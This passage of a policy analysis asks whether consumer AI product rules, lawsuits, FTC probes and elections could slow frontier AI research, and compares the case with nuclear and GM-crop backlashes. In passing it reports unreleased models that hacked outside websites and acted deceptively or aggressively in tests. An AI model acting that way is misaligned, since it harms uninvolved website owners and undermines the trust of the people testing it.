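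All three results depend on the elasticity $\varepsilon$. If research speed were proportional to research compute ($\varepsilon = 1$), they would be 16.6, 18.8 and 23.2 months. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, they would be 17.3, 18.4 and 20.6 months.

Compute growth also shortens the delay, because a delayed developer catches up partly by receiving more chips. In Gan's baseline, halving the research share delays the end by 4.1 months, but the delay would be 7.5 months if compute didn't grow. The assumed growth is fast but not unreasonable for Anthropic, whose compute spending is quadrupling every year, while OpenAI's is tripling (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

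The most important limitation is that revenue doesn't affect compute in the model. Gan treats $K$ as given, which is reasonable over 18 months if developers buy compute well in advance, but it means that the 10 percent shortage is an input. Somebody would have to estimate separately how much revenue a product rule costs developers and how much of that money they would have spent on chips.

The cases also follow only one developer, but a backlash could hurt one company more than its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing developers and finds that when one slows down, the others slow down too, but by less. If consumer anger reduced OpenAI's research but not Anthropic's or Google's, the end of the window might hardly move.

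#### What the freed compute is for

Freed compute shortens the window only if it goes to capability research. If it went to safety research instead, product rules could reduce the danger without lengthening the window, as in Gan's scenario, where compute is moved from customers to safety research.

Developers have little commercial reason to make that choice. Safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If the company divided freed chips the same way, nearly all of them would go to other research.

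### Models that stay inside the company

Most product rules take effect when a company offers a model to the public, so each new duty makes internal use cheaper by comparison. SB 1119's risk assessment, for example, doesn't apply to a model that only employees use. A developer could respond by selling a weaker model and keeping the strongest one for its researchers. For the stronger model, it would avoid the assessment, any lawsuits and the cost of serving millions of people.

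An unreleased model brings in no direct revenue. According to Sacra, many businesses use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them when a new release changes which model is better. A company that held back its best model for a year would probably lose customers to a rival that didn't, and so have less money to develop its next one. Companies therefore have the most reason to withhold a model when releasing it would bring in little money and carry a large legal risk.

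Companies have also withheld products from only some users. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not offer its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union because it considered the regulatory environment there unpredictable. It still planned to release them elsewhere. Excluding a region or an age group costs less than withholding a model from everyone, and there is little evidence that product rules have yet made a frontier developer withhold one entirely.

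If a developer kept a new model to itself, the date on which AI became capable of causing a catastrophe would stay about the same, but researchers outside the company would have less time to prepare. Suppose that date is 18 months after the model is completed, and the developer withholds the model for the first six. Its own safety staff could use the model for all 18 months, while academics and independent laboratories would have 12. These outside researchers would also have less opportunity to find faults that the company had missed.

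The public would have trouble noticing if a developer moved compute freed by falling product sales into research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12 percent of its research and development compute in one week of July. It also plans to place independent evaluators inside the company to monitor such figures. If another developer kept its best model internal and published nothing comparable, falling sales of its public products would look like a slowdown even if its research was speeding up.

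## Whether product rules lead to frontier rules or take their place

A chatbot law that does not affect frontier training in 2026 could still lengthen the alignment window if it makes a frontier law easier to pass in 2027. Premise 5 is that this does not happen. A more pessimistic view is that product rules cause *displacement*, using up political energy that frontier rules would need. The opposite is *spillover*, in which anger about products, or the laws and agencies it produces, makes frontier rules easier to pass. Both can happen at once, and there is some evidence for each.

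### Satisfied voters and busy legislators

*The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), by the political scientist Murray Edelman, describes how displacement could work. Most people can't follow what a regulator does after a law passes. They know the government acted on something that alarmed them, so they stop paying attention. Companies and other organized groups keep following the details, and they get much of what they want from how officials enforce the law. Edelman called the effect on everyone else symbolic reassurance. His examples included American antitrust law and utility regulation, which stayed popular even though they often did little to restrain the companies.

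If this account fits AI, public demand for regulation should fall after a visible law passes. It hasn't fallen noticeably. After more than a year and a half of new state AI laws, most Americans polled by Quinnipiac in September 2026 still wanted independent safety standards. But many of them have probably never heard of their own state's chatbot law, so it couldn't have reassured them. A widely publicized federal law for children would be a better test.

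*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best-known experiments on competing worries about AI. In the experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. That is a good reply to critics who say talk of extinction distracts the public from present problems. The experiments did not test whether government action on present problems weakens support for frontier rules. Some participants read about immediate harms, but learning that a problem exists is different from learning that the government has dealt with it. A direct test would tell a random half of the participants that their state had just passed a chatbot law, then ask everyone how much they wanted rules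 on frontier training.

Legislators also have limited time. Lenhart (2026) reports in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* that congressional committees have just over half as many staff as at their peak in the early 1990s. Lenhart argues that the shortage leads to shallow investigations and to narrow, uncontroversial bills that lobbyists often influence or even write. An understaffed committee may manage only one large AI bill at a time, and a bill to protect children is easier to explain than one about training runs. In one small example, Senator Cruz decided to drop a session on AI legislation and concentrate on child safety.

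California's legislature dealt with both consumer products and frontier AI at the same time. In early September 2026, Governor Newsom signed one law on certifying independent AI evaluators and another on registering AI auditors, and a day later he signed 13 child-safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The two kinds of rules may also help each other, since SB 1119 creates work for people who audit chatbots for risks to children, and some of them could later audit frontier developers.

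Governments abroad also worked on both product rules and frontier rules that month. Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, list a European Commission proposal for a minimum age of 15 on social networks and a British plan to make devices block nude images for children. They also list *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which 20 governments and the European Union adopted. A call takes much less effort than a law, so this is only mild evidence that governments had time for both.

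A shortage of time therefore looks like a problem mainly for Congress, and even there opposition has also blocked bills. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills. The fast track saves floor time, but it usually lets a single senator stop a bill by objecting.

### Child safety as the price of preemption

Product rules can also displace frontier rules through a trade, in which Congress passes federal product rules and in return takes away the states' power to regulate AI. Stan (2026) reports in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that the White House was negotiating such a trade with senators in June 2026. It would have blocked state AI laws for three years in exchange for Congress passing the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which deals with unauthorized AI copies of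 people's voices and likenesses.

Negotiators would have reason to give up frontier rules before product rules. Politicians gain by passing popular laws on child safety and deepfakes, while a state frontier law has only a small group of committed defenders, and few voters would notice if it disappeared.

So far, however, concern about children has protected the frontier laws. In the summer of 2025 Congress came close to imposing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with exceptions for child safety, then rejected it because she thought the exceptions were too weak. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act the month before, and Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months later. The moratorium could have made both laws useless, and they survived largely because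 senators wanted to protect other state laws on children and musicians.

This spillover is real, but it depends on how broad the moratorium is. Blackburn also led the Senate work on the trade in 2026, so she was evidently willing to stop defending state laws in return for federal product rules. Congress can also write preemption more narrowly. The House discussion draft of June 2026 spared state laws on the use of AI, which removes parents' groups' main reason to object.

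Labor unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission rejected the draft federal AI bill within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). They may have been defending product rules, because the draft would have displaced a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on labeling AI content. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". A sponsor could probably satisfy one of these camps without satisfying the other.

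The November election made supporting preemption riskier for politicians. Democratic groups ran advertisements against Republican House members over a 2025 vote that would have gutted state AI laws, and several of those members lost (Curi, *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*, 2026). Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but they can't pass a frontier law alone. They would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster and, if President Trump vetoed the bill, about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him. Any federal frontier law before 2029 will therefore probably require a bargain with people who want preemption.

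### How anger about products could help

In a 2023 forum essay on society's response to AI risk, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett was optimistic that governments were very willing to regulate AI, even without a campaign about extinction. He therefore thought that people worried about catastrophe should be more selective about general advocacy and put more effort into the problems society was least likely to solve by default, including the quality of the rules.

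Critics replied that the governance measures of 2023 came about because people in the AI safety community had worked hard for them, and that the situation would have been very different without that work. Both sides had some evidence. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021 and China regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2022, before many officials talked about AI catastrophe. But those were mostly rules on products and uses, whereas President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report their largest training runs, owed much more to specialists in catastrophic risk. The exchange suggests that product rules arrive by default but frontier rules need somebody to design them. The expert group behind SB 53 fits the same pattern.

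Specialists can write a frontier rule, but they may not be able to keep it in place. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 with little political damage. An angry public could make such a reversal politically harder, as it did with the moratorium. This may be a more realistic hope than voters demanding a training rule themselves.

Brookings is more confident in *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025), which cites cars, television and the internet as cases where problems accumulated, the public called for intervention and policymakers responded with oversight. The history is fair, but it mostly concerns products, so it supports premise 2 better than it supports spillover.

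Medicine provides a closer example. In the early 1960s the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mainly in Europe. Congress reacted in 1962 with a law that made companies prove that drugs worked and gave the Food and Drug Administration much more control over experiments on people. The law covered research because, in the United States, the research itself had exposed patients to the danger. American regulators had never approved thalidomide, but its distributor had sent it to more than 1,000 doctors as an experimental drug.

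### Consumer-protection powers and frontier labs

Regulators can also use their powers over products to investigate companies' internal work. On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, demanding documents on security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The subpoenas followed a series of incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or acted deceptively or aggressively in tests. On October 26, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). People at other AI companies received similar demands.

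The FTC's authority comes from a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices that Congress enacted in 1938. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. Investigators can use marketing materials and incident records to compare what a company told customers about its precautions with what happened internally. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The owner of a website hacked using an AI model might be able to claim such an injury without having used the model.

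These cases can end in orders that apply to the models themselves. In 2021 the FTC made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial-recognition algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A year later the agency and the Justice Department made the company formerly called Weight Watchers delete algorithms built on children's data. FTC orders commonly last 20 years and often require outside assessments, so one settlement could let the agency follow a frontier developer's safety work for years. Curi reports that Anthropic has told investors the investigation could result in significant costs and changes to model design.

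The FTC inquiry is weaker evidence for premise 5 than it first appears, though. It isn't a rule, and the FTC's power to conduct it didn't come from the new laws on chatbots and deepfakes. Its cause is also uncertain. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* links the demands to growing public concern about frontier models, which is different from anger about chatbots. A political quarrel may also explain part of the FTC's interest, since Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably keep receiving disproportionate government scrutiny.

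The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force due to assess AI's risks and opportunities by about the end of January 2027. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the task force as part of the White House's largely voluntary approach to frontier AI. Ferguson has agreed that companies shouldn't release unsafe systems, but it's less clear why he would want slower research. FTC investigations can also be slow. The one into Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica scandal lasted about 16 months, nearly as long as the alignment window in Gan's baseline.

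#### Florida's request

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, tried more directly to use a product harm as grounds for limiting frontier training. On September 28, 2026, he asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. He made the request in a suit that accuses the company of spurring young people to crime and violence (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The request followed a lawsuit that summer over ChatGPT's alleged connection to a mass shooting (Bonifacic, 2026, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*). Uthmeier argued that OpenAI could not properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

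The ban on minors fits the alleged harm, but the restriction on new models fits it less well. Halting development wouldn't make the existing chatbot safer, and judges generally limit an injunction to what the injury in the case requires. Even so, a Republican official in a case about teenagers asked for a restriction on training that no American statute contains. The request is unexpected under Premise 5. If a judge granted even part of it, the order would link product harm to a frontier rule, which could refute the premise.

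Consumers can also use the courts to oppose a slowdown. Lau and colleagues report that four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action after Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives agreed in September to slow down. The subscribers allege that the companies behind these products broke antitrust law by coordinating. Customers who pay for better models have an interest in getting them sooner. If the suit succeeds, developers would find it harder to pace frontier work together without the government's permission.

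### The candidates who won in November

Backlash could spill over into frontier rules through elections if voters who are angry about electricity bills choose politicians who also want those rules. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $72.3 million in 2026 spending by AI-focused political action committees, with $44.4 million from groups in favor of strict rules and $27.9 million from groups opposed to them.

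The groups in favor don't all have the same goals. The Public First network worries about catastrophic risk and wants binding rules for frontier developers. A second set of groups, which Gage calls AI Populists, thinks the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors fund these groups, which mainly try to defeat industry-backed candidates.

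All four Democrats Gage lists for Public First won: Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in California. Of the five Republicans listed for the group, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. All ten of the populist groups' targets lost, and nine of them were Republicans.

Predicting a Democratic win in every race would have gotten eight of Public First's nine results right. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effects of the money are hard to separate from those of the Democratic wave. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, also find it unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results, although their organization, the Center for AI Safety, would have reason to claim credit.

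The winners may still influence frontier rules, whatever got them elected. Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. Marwick (2026) reports in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* that Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, called for a federal agency to regulate frontier models, and that Rutinel co-sponsored Colorado's 2024 AI law. Rutinel is the closest example of spillover in these results, because he worked on a product rule about discrimination and then won a seat in Congress with support from people who worry about catastrophe.

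But a large part of the money for the campaign for frontier rules came from a frontier developer, not from people angry about products. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. The company may sincerely want frontier rules, but it also has an interest in what they contain.

Many other winners made no commitment about frontier models. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against tech companies or data centers, according to an analysis quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). A new member who promised lower power bills could easily vote for a data center law and consider the promise kept. Some politicians do connect criticism of tech companies to the risks of frontier AI. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked the "titans of Silicon Valley" for building bunkers while warning that their own technology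 risks human extinction, Curi reports.

Investigations are the part of the agenda that Democrats can carry out without the president's signature. According to Lau and colleagues, Senator Ed Markey joked on election night that officials would have to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. Hearings could reveal how companies use unreleased models, which the state laws' confidential summaries don't. They could draw on material such as a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing. But the promised investigations also cover surveillance, chips, Elon Musk and the Federal Communications Commission, and the committees' small staffs will have to choose among them.

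### Three earlier backlashes

Anger about a technology has sometimes reached the research behind it. The three cases below had quite different outcomes.

#### Nuclear fallout

In the 1950s, open-air nuclear weapons tests spread radioactive fallout around the world. Scientists and volunteers in St. Louis collected roughly 300,000 baby teeth to measure how much radioactive strontium children were absorbing. On one day in November 1961, an estimated 50,000 American women protested against nuclear weapons. Two years later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

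The negotiators of the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests, partly because the Americans and Soviets couldn't agree on how many inspections were needed to catch cheating. The American military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the country keep up an active underground program and modern weapons laboratories. The United States did both, carrying out about 45 tests a year from 1964 to 1970, compared with about 24 a year from 1951 to 1958. Roughly two-thirds of its 1,030 tests came after 1963.

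By removing most of the fallout, the 1963 treaty gave many protesters what they most wanted, but it also took away their most persuasive evidence. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer describes how the movement against nuclear weapons then declined, partly for other reasons, such as the Vietnam War. Governments did not finish negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has still not come into force.

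#### Genetically modified food

American genetically modified soybeans reached Europe in 1996, soon after the mad cow disease crisis had damaged trust in food regulators. Shoppers objected, supermarkets removed genetically modified ingredients, and by 1999 enough governments opposed new approvals to block them for about five years.

In this case, public anger did affect research. A 2003 review for the European Commission by Lheureux and colleagues found that notifications of field trials had fallen by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001, and that 61 percent of the private companies that answered their survey had canceled research projects on genetically modified organisms. European law required official consent before anyone released a modified plant into the environment, whether for sale or for an experiment. Researchers also had to grow their crops in open fields, where protesters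 could find and destroy them.

Much of the work in plant biotechnology continued outside Europe. American regulators approved a record number of field releases, nearly 1,200, in 2002. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe.

#### Nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power stopped individual plants and eventually whole national programs. Austrians voted in 1978, by 50.5 to 49.5 percent, not to switch on a finished reactor. In the United States, utilities canceled nearly half of the roughly 250 reactors they had ordered, but protest was only one reason. Electricity demand also grew more slowly than the utilities had expected, and interest rates rose. Many of the cancellations came before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

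Nuclear research suffered along with construction. Nuclear technology received about three-quarters of public spending on energy research in the International Energy Agency's member countries in 1974 and about a fifth by 2015, though part of that decline reflects new spending on other kinds of energy. A clearer example is the experimental fast reactor at Kalkar, Germany, which was finished in 1985 at a cost of about 7 billion marks. The state government refused the final operating permit, and the reactor never ran.

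| Backlash | What the rules covered | What happened to research |
|---|---|---|
| Fallout, to 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | American tests rose from about 24 a year (1951–58) to about 45 (1964–70) |
| Modified food in Europe, from 1996 | Every release into the environment, including experiments | Field-trial notifications fell by about three-quarters (1998–2001) |
| Nuclear power, from the 1970s | Every reactor, including prototypes | Share of public energy research fell from about 75% (1974) to 20% (2015) |

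### What decided the outcome, and how AI compares

The cases differ most clearly in whether researchers could continue unnoticed. Weapons designers could test underground, but plant scientists needed open fields and reactor engineers needed a large building with a permit. In this respect, frontier training mostly resembles weapons testing. A developer can train a model and use it internally without affecting anyone outside or leaving evidence like the fallout once measured in children's teeth.

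The incidents of 2026 were an exception. When unreleased models broke into outside websites, internal work harmed people who had nothing to do with it, much as fallout from nuclear tests did. OpenAI responded by cutting its frontier training off from the live internet. That is a sensible precaution, but it could have a similar political effect to moving nuclear tests underground. If containment works, the incidents will stop and public pressure will decline, while the research that caused the incidents continues.

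The scope of the rules also mattered. European law on modified plants covered both experiments and sales, but the EU's AI Act exempts research done before a model reaches the market. American chatbot laws leave a similar gap. Data centers are the part of AI most like the reactor at Kalkar, because a state can refuse them a permit.

The outcome for modified crops depended partly on money. Companies had paid for the research in the hope of selling seeds, and European supermarkets destroyed that market. A boycott of chatbots would probably hurt frontier research less, because developers also sell to businesses. The weapons laboratories did not depend on consumer sales.

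They also had a government that considered their work essential. The Trump administration views frontier AI similarly, as part of competition with China. A broad restriction on research is unlikely while that view lasts. Most European governments did not see genetically modified maize as vital to national security, so they lost less by giving up the research.

Three well-known cases can't establish a general law, and their conditions overlap too much to tell which condition mattered most. The comparison with Europe also leaves out a possible reason to slow AI, which is to give scientists time to learn how to control it. Nobody hoped to delay a dangerous crop for that reason, and the rest of the world remained free to continue plant research when Europe lost a few years of it. In AI, foreign competitors would limit what a national slowdown could gain, as they would with a freeze on data centers.

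Slowness may be the most serious obstacle to spillover. European resistance to genetically modified food was unusually quick, yet approvals halted only two to three years after the first shipments. California took 15 months to get from the veto of SB 1047 to the day SB 53 took effect, even though its legislature already wanted a frontier law. If the new Congress began in January 2027 and moved as fast as California, its law would bind developers from about April 2028. An 18-month window that opened at the start of 2027 would then have about three months left.
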